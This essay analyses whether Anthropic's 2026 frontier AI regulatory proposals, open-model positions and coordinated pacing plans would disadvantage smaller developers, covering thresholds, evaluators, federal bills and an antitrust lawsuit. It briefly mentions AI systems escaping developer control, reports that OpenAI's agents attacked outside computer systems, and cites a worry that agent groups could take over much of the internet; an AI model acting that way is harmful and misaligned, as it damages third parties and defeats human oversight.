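The computing condition is easier to meet than it sounds. A common way to estimate training FLOP is to multiply the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold. O'Keefe and Frazier's figure of roughly $100 million for 10^26 FLOP in 2023 implies about $10 million for 10^25. Many startups can raise that much, so the revenue and spending conditions are mainly what exclude small developers.

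Anthropic doesn't define "AI-derived revenue", so the term may or may not include the advertising that Meta sells with the help of AI. It also doesn't say whether research spending includes the chips and electricity used for training, or whether a company must count its affiliates' revenue. These gaps don't matter for a company as large as OpenAI, but they could determine whether the rules cover a company near the threshold.

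Still, Anthropic gave figures that outsiders can test. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, criticized OpenAI's proposal for describing preemption in far more detail than its threshold definitions.

### Seven companies

The table applies the test to seven companies. "No figure" means the data are missing, and any likely answer in the same cell is an inference from the company's size and products.

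| Company | Over 10^25 FLOP? | Over $500 million in AI revenue? | Over $1 billion in AI research? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very likely; no figure | Yes, $17 billion in one quarter | Very likely; no figure | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | Very likely; no figure | Very likely; no figure | Very likely; no figure | Almost certainly |
| Meta | Yes, 3.8 × 10^25 in 2024 | Depends on whether advertising counts | Very likely; no figure | Almost certainly |
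| Mistral | No figure | No figure | No figure | Unclear |
| Cohere | No figure | No figure | No figure | Unclear |
| DeepSeek (China) | Not in 2024; no later figure | No figure | No figure | Unclear |
| A startup selling a contract-review tool built on Claude | No | No | No | No |

Meta published the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 threshold. Both companies' figures are two years old, and DeepSeek may well have passed the threshold since.

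The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* said the threshold would cover a small number of companies. Coverage at the time listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. If that is right, the rules would mostly apply to Anthropic and its main competitors.

The missing figures matter most for Mistral and Cohere. Either could probably afford to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, so whether the rules covered it would depend on the financial conditions. Anthropic took in $500 million about every three days in the third quarter of 2026. A company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would have the same duties as Anthropic but less than 1 percent of its revenue. If the framework puts smaller rivals at a disadvantage, companies like these are the most likely to be affected.

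Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US government and doesn't explain how an American agency would enforce it against a Chinese company with no American offices or assets, such as DeepSeek. If a rule bound Mistral but couldn't be enforced against DeepSeek, it would favor DeepSeek over Mistral, which Anthropic is unlikely to want.

### Duties for a covered developer

The duties concern four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A covered developer would have to:

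- publish and follow a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it, and certify each year that the company had complied;
- publish a risk report at least every six months, covering its public models and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally;
- publish a system card, a document on a model's abilities and test results, when it releases a model that is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards than earlier ones;
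- report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days;
- hire at least one independent evaluator;
- protect its models against theft by outsiders and by its own staff, and regularly test those defenses.

It would also need an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns, and could not punish those who went to the authorities.

Large developers already do some of this. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that the law would formalize practices it and many other frontier companies already followed, such as publishing safety policies and system cards. A mid-sized developer that crossed the threshold would probably have more to set up.

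The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer about how dangerous the models were. Anthropic admits that few organizations can do this work yet. It suggests government funding to help new evaluators start, possibly a licensing system, and a shared industry fund to pay evaluators.

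How companies split the cost of such a fund could matter a good deal to a smaller developer. Anthropic and OpenAI would cover most of it if companies paid in proportion to their revenue, but a flat fee for every covered developer would take the largest share of revenue from the smallest. Anthropic doesn't say which arrangement it prefers.

It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, it suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

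### Power to block a release

Anthropic offered lawmakers several ways for the government to stop a dangerous model, which could be combined. Under one option, an agency could act if a developer had not completed its reports or evaluation, had used an unqualified or biased evaluator, or had given the evaluator too little time or access. The agency could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

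The agency could then seek a fine or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use. Fines for failing to test or report would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. A smaller developer would therefore pay less for the same violations, but a ban on new releases would not be adjusted for revenue.

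Anthropic also listed ways lawmakers could limit the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for each remedy or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk. Another safeguard, against regulatory capture, would require the agency to hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards and forbid it to favor or disfavor a developer for reasons unrelated to safety. A developer that suspected favoritism could ask a court for a fast review. The safeguard would help a challenger fight a biased decision, but it would also prevent the agency from going easier on a covered developer because it was small.

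### Preemption under the framework

Anthropic would accept overriding state law only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. Even then, federal law would override state rules only on the specific matters it regulated, such as catastrophic-risk testing of covered models, and courts would resolve doubtful cases in favor of the states. Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

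If federal law displaced state testing rules only for "covered models," states could presumably still regulate developers below the federal threshold. A small developer exempt from the federal rules could therefore still have to comply with California's.

### Could the threshold reach smaller companies later?

A developer whose $200 million in AI revenue doubles every year will pass $500 million in the second year. If it also meets the computing condition, it goes from no duties to all of them, because Anthropic proposes no lighter rules in between. Developers would get six months from the law's enactment to engage an evaluator, but Anthropic includes no such period for a company that crosses the threshold years later. Giving newly covered companies a year's notice would easily fix this.

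Anthropic's proposal would adjust the $500 million revenue threshold for inflation. At 3 percent inflation, it would rise to about $670 million after ten years. The proposal doesn't adjust the $1 billion threshold for research spending, so rising prices alone would gradually push more companies over it.

Better chips would make training less expensive and bring more companies above 10^25 FLOP. Better training methods, however, reduce the FLOP needed for a given ability, so a dangerous model could stay below that threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that "the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall" and suggests that lawmakers might then want a threshold based on what a model can do.

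It doesn't specify whether the revenue and spending conditions would still apply after that change. If they did, a ten-person company could develop a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon and have no obligations under these rules. If they didn't, that company would have to meet requirements designed for companies with thousands of employees, which makes the possible change a bigger risk to small developers than the threshold Anthropic proposed.

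The framework also doesn't settle whether a company that adapts someone else's model "develops" a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and adjusts it with a thousandth of that computation. The total exceeds the threshold, but the company supplied very little of it. A startup would be exempt anyway because of its size, but a software company with $600 million in AI revenue would not know whether it had to comply.

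Finally, the government could later change which companies the rules cover. Anthropic wants an agency to review the coverage criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academics and civil society, but leaves open whether the agency could change them itself or only recommend changes to Congress. Unlike most startups, large developers can afford to take part in every review. If the agency could change the criteria, they might gradually shift in the large companies' favor, even if Congress had started with a generous exemption. Anthropic does call for procedural and judicial limits on the agency's discretion.

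### The draft bill that leaked in October

Reporting on the leaked draft focused on the power to block models and paid little attention to which developers the bill would cover. The draft was based on the June framework, so its threshold is probably the same or similar. But the figure is missing, and a lower threshold would also cover Mistral and Cohere.

The draft does contain some exact numbers, which concern danger, not company size. As Stanciuc reports, the government could block a model only if all of the following were true:

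- the risk was foreseeable and imminent;
- it involved more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
- it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

A model likely to enable a cyberattack that cost hospitals $700 million and seriously injured 30 patients would meet neither numerical test. A much larger danger still a year away might not count as imminent. Anthropic's June framework had required only a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, so the draft set a higher bar for blocking a model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the damage and injury figures came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

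The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue an order against a developer. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. A covered developer of any size could therefore keep selling its model until it lost in court, whereas under a licensing system it would have to wait for permission. That is a real advantage for a company with one product and little cash.

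Stanciuc reports that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. But Cimino said, in comments that Mowshowitz reprinted, that the power to suspend models would not replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls. The difference matters to Anthropic because export controls took its models offline in June.

#### Evaluators paid by the developer

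Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they examined could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. They could certify their own qualifications, and Hashim writes that the department could never set standards for them. The draft left out much of what Anthropic had suggested in June to discourage companies from shopping for lenient evaluators, including licensing and random assignment.

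Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". That would be bad for safety, and it was part of the reason for the backlash. But cheap audits would also help a developer just above the threshold. Strict licensing would limit the supply of evaluators and probably raise their prices, which Anthropic could pay more easily than Mistral. On this point, the rule safety advocates wanted would be harder on smaller developers than Anthropic's draft.

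#### State laws

The draft would override state rules for frontier AI on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim says it would displace SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. States could still enforce laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers, and people could still sue under state common law, which courts develop through their decisions.

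Anthropic's proposal could relieve some small developers of duties they have now, such as the transparency report that SB 53 requires of every frontier developer. If the federal law overrode that requirement and exempted developers below $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in research spending, a small frontier developer would not have to follow either the state or the federal rule. Whether the draft has this effect depends on the threshold, which it does not specify, and on the preemption clause, which Anthropic has promised to revise.

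### How SB 53 and the House proposals draw the line

The state Senate passed SB 53 by a vote of 37–0 before the final amendments, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). Anthropic had supported the bill's exemption for smaller companies.

The closest comparison in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes its two categories of developer, which started at $50 million and $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates' revenue. The draft would also have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

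The next table applies the three proposals to imaginary developers whose revenue comes entirely from AI. It assumes that any model above 10^26 FLOP counts as a frontier model under the House draft.

| Developer | Anthropic's framework | SB 53 | June House draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $600 million revenue | All duties | None | Depends on its definition of a frontier model |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 million revenue, $300 million research | None | Lighter duties | None |
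| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $100 million revenue, $400 million research | None | Lighter duties | Lower category |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $2 billion research | All duties | Lighter duties | None |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $10 billion revenue | All duties | All duties | Upper category |

A developer with a large model and $100 million in revenue would do best under Anthropic's framework, since both of the others would place duties on it. This weighs against the claim that Anthropic's rules target small companies. However, Anthropic's rules would cover a developer with $600 million in revenue and a smaller model, while California's would not, because Anthropic's computing threshold is ten times lower. A mid-sized company could reasonably object to that difference, though the lower threshold also covers more models that might be dangerous.

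Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned the frontier oversight part of the House draft into the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, they introduced it on July 23, seven weeks after the draft, with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It is unclear whether the bill kept the $50 million category or what thresholds Trahan's later revision sets.

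Hashim thought the July version of FRONTIER was stronger than Anthropic's leaked draft, mainly because it set standards and licensing rules for evaluators and made it easier to block a dangerous model. He thought Anthropic's draft had better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. The two treated state laws mostly alike, but FRONTIER, unlike Anthropic's draft, did not stop states from suspending a model.

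### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by December 4. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that followed.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests models | Main powers |
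|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside companies | Binding safety standards; power to block a release; limits on growth in capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

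All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, since Obernolte has not formally joined the new version of FRONTIER. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If a bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, which Democrats will control.

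These proposals give the government more power than Anthropic's leaked draft did, so their definition of a covered company matters more to a small developer. A covered startup could have to wait for approval under the MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act would make it liable for unintended actions its models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act could also keep the leading companies in their current order, because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, cap how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing frontier models. If one company scores 100 on some measure of capability, its challenger scores 50, and neither may improve by more than 20 percent a year, they could score at most about 249 and 124 after five years. The challenger could never catch a leader that kept improving at the maximum rate. A fixed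 limit on the computing power used for any one model would have the opposite effect, because the leader would reach it first and the challenger could keep growing until it got there too. The effect of the industry-wide limit on the pace of AI progress that Amodei called for in November would likewise depend on its design.

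## Would limits on open models and joint safety talks shut out competitors?

Limits on open-weight models could hurt small companies even if every safety law exempted them, because many startups build their products on models that other developers give away. The joint safety talks that Anthropic wants with its main rivals are less of a threat to small developers. If the largest labs agreed to slow down, companies outside the agreement could catch up, so customers would be the most likely to lose out.

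In August 2026, Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses. Amodei told critics of regulation that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while "advantaging smaller competitors" (Fortune, 2026). He pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic has favored exempt companies with low revenue or spending. But an exemption from safety duties would not help a startup that lost access to the model it depends on.

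### What Anthropic has asked for on open models

The dispute over open models escalated in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a lower cost. According to PPC Land, reports then emerged that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and other companies published a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. The State of AI counts 25 companies behind the letter and PPC Land counts 77 signatories, perhaps because more signed later. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), that left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that it, Google and OpenAI all depend on.

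Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Quartz (2026) lists the three policies he supports instead:

1. tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to authoritarian governments;
2. a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation;
3. mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed and from any country, with an exemption for less capable models from startups and academia.

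Critics infer that Anthropic wants more than these documented requests. Sacks suggested that the company was using safety concerns to shield its closed models from competition, and others accused it of quietly lobbying for restrictions. The reports of these accusations cite no document in which Anthropic asks for a ban. Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter is weak evidence for the accusations, because Amodei explained that he rejected the letter's claims that open models make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to AI helps cyber defenders more than attackers.

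Amodei also argued against banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". In the same statement, published by Anthropic, he conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". His opposition to the policy that would have protected Anthropic most directly counts in his favor. But he made the statement under pressure, after his two biggest closed-model rivals had signed the letter. All three policies he supports would also restrain some of Anthropic's competitors.

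| Request | Competitors it would restrict | Possible effect on small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Chinese developers | Fewer or weaker Chinese models to build on |
| Action against distillation | Developers that train on other companies' outputs | Legal risk for a startup that trains a small model on a larger one's answers |
| Safety tests for highly capable models | All developers of such models, especially open-weight makers | Loss of any open model that fails |

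### Who relies on open models?

Businesses use open models to avoid depending on a single supplier, and researchers use them because they can study and modify them freely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) also lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorized cybersecurity testing as uses for open models. A hospital, for example, can run an open model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building. A security tester can use one to write attack code that a closed model might refuse to produce.

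Open models also limit what Anthropic can charge customers who never use them. Suppose a startup could run an open model for $10,000 a month, but Claude makes fewer mistakes, which is worth another $15,000 a month to the startup. Anthropic can charge up to $25,000 a month before the startup switches. If the open model became unavailable, only the prices of other closed models would limit Anthropic's price. Closed labs therefore stand to gain from restrictions on open models even if few customers switch to closed ones.

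The companies behind the letter had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models, and it would also lose sales to China under stricter export controls. Meta has released open models. It is harder to explain why Google and OpenAI signed, since restrictions on open models would presumably bring them customers as well. One explanation is that signing a letter requires little of a company. OpenAI has an open model, but it has also warned policymakers about the risks of powerful ones. It told Axios that open source should exist within a national framework, which it has not described in detail.

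### One test with different consequences

Anthropic wants the same safety tests for open and closed models, but failing would be a much bigger problem for the maker of an open one. If an open model and a closed model both gave useful advice on making a biological weapon, the closed model's developer could add a filter that blocks such questions, watch for suspicious accounts and cut them off. The open model's developer could add a filter too, but anyone who downloaded the model could try to remove it, and the developer could not see what they did next. That developer would have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model itself to pass reliably, or else not publish the model.

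The exemption for startups would not prevent this. A startup that builds on an open model doesn't have to test it, but it can't use the model if the original developer fails the test and decides not to release it. The startup could keep using an older version, which would gradually fall behind.

American officials cannot easily make a Chinese company such as Moonshot AI test its models, so a testing rule that applied to models from any country would need a penalty for untested models. The obvious penalty is to keep them off the American market. For a startup using Moonshot's Kimi, that would be much the same as the ban that Amodei opposes. Lawmakers could soften the effect by letting an American company or a government laboratory do the testing, since anyone with a model's parameters can test it.

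Without knowing the standards, no one can say how many open models would fail them. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but the administration had not yet worked out detailed standards for either.

### Distillation and chips

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can reproduce much of the original's ability at much lower cost. In June 2026, Anthropic alleged in a letter to the Senate that the Chinese company Alibaba had carried out "the largest known distillation attack" against it.

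Amodei's argument against distillation is about national security. Export controls are supposed to keep China from building the most powerful AI by limiting its supply of chips, but distillation lets Chinese developers get some of the same abilities with fewer chips. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in opposing distillation, because a competitor that copies Claude and gives away the result uses Anthropic's own work to take its customers. Most companies would object to that, whatever they thought about AI safety.

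The Trump administration, which disagrees with Anthropic about much else, shares its opposition to Chinese distillation. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said his agency regards the practice as intellectual property theft, and OpenAI has also warned against it. Defenders of open models fear that this approach would restrict models whose developers copied nobody. Their fear is reasonable, because AI-written text is all over the internet and any model trained on it may pick up another model's phrasing. A large company accused of distillation could hire experts to prove it developed its model independently, but a small one might withdraw the model instead.

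The letter's signatories wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful distillation. Anthropic could then pursue a company that had copied Claude, and the government would not have to restrict open models in general. This seems better for small companies, but it would do little about a Chinese developer beyond the reach of American courts.

In November, Amodei named three bills on chip exports that he wants Congress to pass, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Export controls don't restrict American startups, so his support for them doesn't fit well with the charge that Anthropic wants to hold back small American companies. The controls could still make strong free models scarcer, because Chinese developers with fewer chips would probably release weaker ones.

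### Is the security case strong enough?

Amodei has two main security arguments about open models. The first is that nobody can withdraw an open model after publication, so testing it afterwards is too late. The second is that attackers may have a built-in advantage in biology. If someone uses AI to find a flaw in a web browser, its maker can often send every user a fix within days, but a vaccine against a dangerous virus made with AI may take many months to develop and distribute. The letter's claim that wide access favors defenders could therefore be right about software but wrong about biology.

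Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thought that restricting access might favor large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities. An American testing rule would not prevent Moonshot AI from publishing a model in China, and a criminal could still download it. Unless other countries adopted similar rules, the American rule would protect people much less, while American startups would still bear the full cost of complying.

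Anthropic can answer that its three requests work together. With fewer chips and less distillation, Chinese developers would take longer to produce dangerous open models, and U.S. testing would then block more of the supply. This makes sense as a security policy, but it could also weaken the main source of cheap alternatives to Claude. The effect on small companies depends mostly on how dangerous a model has to be before the rule stops its release. If only models that gave real help with biological weapons failed, startups would lose very few of the models they use now.

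### What *We Must Pace the Frontier* asks for

The second policy that could affect competitors is coordination among the leading labs. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps, which he said did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company lets in an outside team, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents.
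2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei called for action now because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their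 models safe, not halting training.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and, according to Amodei, had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November. He compared them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR has no such power over Anthropic. Amodei's November proposal for a law on embedded evaluators partly addresses this objection.

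The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support. He suggested that the government could mediate, and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

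Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Lawfare explains that courts treat plainly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by showing that they had benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

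An agreement to produce less usually belongs in the first group, because scarcity raises prices. An agreement to improve products more slowly can also hurt customers. Suppose four AI companies each spend $10 billion a year on improving their models, mostly to keep customers from switching to a rival. If only one cuts its spending to $6 billion, it loses customers to the others. If all four agree to the same cut, none does, and each saves $4 billion while customers pay the same prices for models that improve more slowly.

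Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible reason for safety-minded companies to coordinate, but it would also appeal to companies that only wanted to save money. Outside checks would make a safety agreement credible, but they would also help a cartel, because cartels tend to break down when members cheat in secret.

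Lawfare calls a coordinated pause a hard case for antitrust law. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not hold up as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument from a society of engineers. The society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court would not accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies could argue that their agreement addressed a specific hazard, but relying on that argument would be risky.

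An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four ways for developers to pause when tests find dangerous capabilities and names antitrust law as a particular obstacle. The table lists the four designs and the nearest equivalent from 2026.

| Design | Do rivals make an agreement? | Nearest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure | No | Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period |
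| Developers agree to pause under certain conditions | Yes | The coordination in Amodei's second step |
| One auditor tests several developers' models, and all pause if any model fails | Yes | None |
| The law requires tests and pauses | No | Amodei's November proposals for legislation |

A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. It would also let Congress decide which smaller developers to exempt. Amodei's turn toward legislation in November is therefore better for competition than a private agreement, although large companies could still influence the law.

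### The Banks-Schiff bill

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Adam Schiff (D-California) backed a bill with a narrow antitrust exemption for AI labs that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. The bill was probably part of the same effort as the exemption Gold reported, which senators had tried to add to the annual defense bill.

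Sharing information about threats is very different from limiting output. Suppose OpenAI discovers that criminals have found a way to make its model write ransomware. It could warn Anthropic and Google, and each could block the method without charging customers more or delaying a product. The next table compares this with other subjects that rivals might discuss. Its last column relies on Mills's short description of the bill.

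| Subject | Likely effect on competition | Would the bill cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new way to misuse AI models | Very little | Yes |
| Which safety tests to run | Could favor methods that large labs already use | Probably not |
| How fast to improve models | Less competition on quality | Probably not |
| Prices or customers | Direct harm to customers | No |

The Banks-Schiff bill would therefore not cover the limits on progress in Amodei's second step. Companies would need a broader waiver or, better, a law. Critics who call the bill a license for a cartel overstate what it would allow, and so do supporters who cite it to defend a slowdown agreement.

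Even a narrow waiver could lead to wider cooperation. Rival companies' staff who regularly discuss safety tests will learn roughly when each company plans to release its next model, because tests come shortly before a release. Congress could reduce this risk by having a government official attend, requiring a record of each meeting, banning discussion of prices and release dates, and ending the waiver after a few years. It could also open the talks to smaller developers, who would benefit at least as much from warnings about new attacks because they have fewer security staff to find them.

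### Critics of the talks

In September, the Trump administration, Cruz and Hawley all strongly opposed the requests for an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" but thought safety talks could go ahead under a different structure.

OpenAI's behavior gives their view some support. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The three companies evidently thought they could do some of this work without a waiver. The request for one could still be sincere, because a company can lawfully discuss some safety problems with rivals and need legal protection to discuss others.

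Felstead (2025) takes the opposite view from Hanley and Rao, arguing in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, and that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating even when it would clearly do good. Lawfare similarly proposed clearer legal protections for safety cooperation. Both positions can be partly right, since a company could want a waiver for safety reasons and later find it commercially useful.

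Mills also describes a complaint about who writes the standards. On September 21 OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards for frontier AI. Critics argue that this call and Amodei's essay were partly designed to entrench the leading companies, and Mills includes Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, in the debate. Cohere has an interest in the outcome because it could have to pass tests that bigger competitors had designed around their own models.

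### Who would gain from a slowdown?

A slowdown that bound only the leading companies would help the ones behind them. Mistral or Cohere could keep improving its models while Anthropic and OpenAI held back, and narrow the gap. Startups that only rent models would gain less, because they would have to wait longer for better ones.

For the same reason, the leaders would have trouble keeping to an agreement unless they could slow down everyone close behind. Amodei's plan would do some of this. He wants governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators and to use export controls to hold back China. His reasons concern security, since a pause that let an authoritarian government take the lead would not make anyone safer. A cartel would want the same protection from outsiders, so these measures are consistent with either motive. Whether they would hurt a mid-sized developer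 depends mostly on the coverage threshold.

The leading labs also disagree about regulation more than the word "cartel" implies. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a frontier safety bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Companies that disagree about safety laws could still agree to slow down, but the terms would be harder to settle.

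### The September lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed an antitrust lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in federal court in Northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs, who also want to represent other consumers, allege that the four companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They are asking for a jury trial, an order to stop the alleged conduct, and damages of three times the losses they can prove.

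The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and have produced no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They say Amodei's essay was an offer that the other companies accepted in their responses, and that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei's call for a waiver shows the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They note that Congress had enacted no exemption and no agency had ordered the companies to slow down.

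These are allegations, and the public record allows another account. Altman and Musk could have agreed with Amodei's essay without promising to do anything. Lehane confirmed that companies were working together, but cooperation on safety is not necessarily an agreement to slow down. He also named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners, which seems to weaken the case against SpaceXAI. The argument about the waiver would be troubling if courts fully accepted it, because a company could then create evidence against itself by asking whether its plans were legal. But by Lehane's timeline, some of the cooperation began before Amodei publicly asked for a waiver, and the companies may have to explain what that early work involved.

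The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and do not need to, since an agreement to limit competition can be illegal even if everyone who made it was sincere. The alleged harm is to customers, not to smaller developers. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes those potentially harmed as paid subscribers. A victory for the plaintiffs would therefore not establish that Anthropic had tried to shut out small rivals.

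To win damages, the plaintiffs would also have to show how much better the models would have been without the alleged agreement, which is difficult because companies rarely publish their release plans. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these questions by early December.

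## Does Anthropic's conduct fit the safety motive or the commercial one?

Anthropic's conduct fits a company that takes the dangers of AI seriously and also protects its own interests. It has supported rules that its largest competitors opposed, and it has angered a White House it had good reason to please. It has resisted giving the government broad power over its own models. Little of this looks like a plan to burden small companies.

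### What each motive would lead Anthropic to do

If Anthropic mainly wants safety, it should support good rules even when it would lose money, customers or political goodwill, whereas if it mainly wants profit, it should support a rule only when its rivals would lose more than it would. Either way, it would probably favor rules that bind every frontier developer, because these could make AI safer and stop less careful competitors from taking its customers. Its support for such rules is therefore weak evidence of either motive.

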